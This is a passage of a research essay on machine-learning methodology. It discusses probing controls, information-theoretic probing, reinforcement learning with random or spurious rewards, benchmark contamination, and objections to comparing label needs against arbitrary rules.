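In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agree that probes need controls but reject the control task. They point out that the best solution to the task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. The task also removes the ambiguity of real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but has only one tag in the control.

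They also argue that, in information theory, learning a task is the same as finding it in the model's activity, because the activity contains exactly as much information about the task as the original sentence. They prefer to measure how much information a full representation adds to the word alone. For English parts of speech, the language model BERT added only 4.4 per cent to what simple word vectors provided.

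The disagreement may matter less in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two measures have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, a measure of how well the probe predicts each label. Label ablation also avoids the argument about total information, because it measures how many labels a learner needs. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend studying how easily a learner can extract information. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) does this by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels, and reports that probes evaluated this way don't need tuning for selectivity.

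Another criticism is that a random target might already be in the model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, known as selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the study, although other experiments suggested the opposite. The researchers therefore questioned whether accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. In a label-ablation experiment, a single arbitrary rule could happen to suit one model's internal activity, so it is safer to draw several rules at random and average the results.

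Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to test particular alternative explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control.

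### Recent studies that combine controls

The closest published experiment to the full design is by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*. They varied the model, the reward, the task and the amount of training data. The rewards came from answer keys, as in the other experiments on mathematics, and the smallest training set was a single question. These are some of the scores:

| Model and task | Before training | Full set, correct rewards | Full set, random rewards | One question, correct rewards |
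|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Operation is part of a benchmark designed to depend little on outside knowledge, and SynLogic is a set of artificial logic puzzles. One question gave Qwen 81 per cent of the full set's gain on MATH-500, but none of the full set's 41-point gain on SynLogic. A researcher who tested only mathematics would have seen a nearly flat curve and could have drawn the wrong conclusion about reasoning in general.

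The study also checked whether Qwen had memorised the questions. Given the first 60 per cent of each question, Qwen completed 21.2 per cent of those in MATH-500 word for word but none in Operation. Random rewards still raised its Operation score by 26.4 points. The researchers conclude that the gain depends on whether the model can already solve a task at least sometimes, which they measure by giving it several attempts at each problem.

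The SynLogic result has another possible cause. The model had never answered the selected question correctly at the start, and the algorithm gets no signal from a question when every answer is wrong. With two easier puzzles, the models did learn, and improved on other puzzles of the same type but not on different types. SynLogic has 35 types, so a single question covers little of the target. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the model's prior ability and the task's variety. Using an arbitrary rule of known length would have helped separate them.

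In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (a different group) tested several models and rewards on fresh arithmetic problems, and attributed the gains from random rewards to contamination. Their Llama model did worse than Qwen on these problems. Even with correct rewards, it did not surpass the best of its 16 initial attempts. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. According to the review, the studies do agree that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

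Comparing results on individual questions can provide more evidence without further training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports that a Qwen model consistently improved on the same LiveMathBench questions whether it was trained with correct, incorrect or random rewards. If the average scores had matched only by chance, the model would probably have improved on different questions under each reward. The overlap suggests that these gains did not depend on the answer key.

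### Objections to the design

An arbitrary target may be unlike anything a laboratory wants, because people's preferences have exceptions and involve familiar ideas, and a random rule may have neither. The experimenter can reduce the difference by using a series of rules, starting with nonsense and moving on to familiar concepts in combinations that nobody could guess, such as "refer questions about children's doses to a pharmacist, except on Mondays". Program-made labels should also contain as many random mistakes as the human ones, since a rule without noise would need far fewer labels. Every rule should use the same answer format because, as Donoway and colleagues explain, models often learn the format from early examples before they learn anything else. These steps make the comparison fairer, but a rule with invented exceptions may still be easier or harder to learn than a value with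 real ones.

A second difficulty is matching the rules by program length, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The experimenter can check that the result is the same in two programming languages chosen in advance. But nobody has a short program for helpfulness that works without a language model, so an exact match is impossible for the targets that matter most. The experimenter can still make a one-sided comparison. Helpfulness would surely need a program longer than 500 bits, so if the chatbot needs fewer labels for helpfulness than for an arbitrary rule with a 500-bit program, simplicity cannot be the reason.

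Simplicity and leakage are also hard to separate because people write most about concepts they find simple, so colours, left and right, and politeness are all common in pretraining text. An experimenter can separate them by including short rules that nobody has written about and complicated targets that are widely discussed. Comparing these shows how much each property reduces the need for labels. If a target is both simple and common, either property might be enough to flatten the curve by itself, in which case there is no fact about which one caused it.

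Even a new rule benefits from pretraining if it uses familiar words, and a learner without pretraining may need more labels for everything. The models in *RENEW* needed around a million comparisons to learn simple environments from scratch, while 1,600 were enough to reduce the errors of already trained models. This difference doesn't directly measure the value of pretraining, because repairing a model is easier than building one. But it is a reason to compare the natural target with arbitrary rules within each model, rather than raw label counts between models.

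A practitioner with a fixed model may not need to know why the curve is flat. If 500 labels are enough for this chatbot, this year's labeling budget is the same whether the target is simple or the model learned much of it in pretraining. The practitioner still needs the degraded system and the fresh test, to check that the test can detect the failures that matter to users and that its questions are new to the model. The reason matters when a laboratory switches to another pretrained model, or adopts a policy that contradicts what its current model learned in pretraining, because 500 labels may then no longer be enough.
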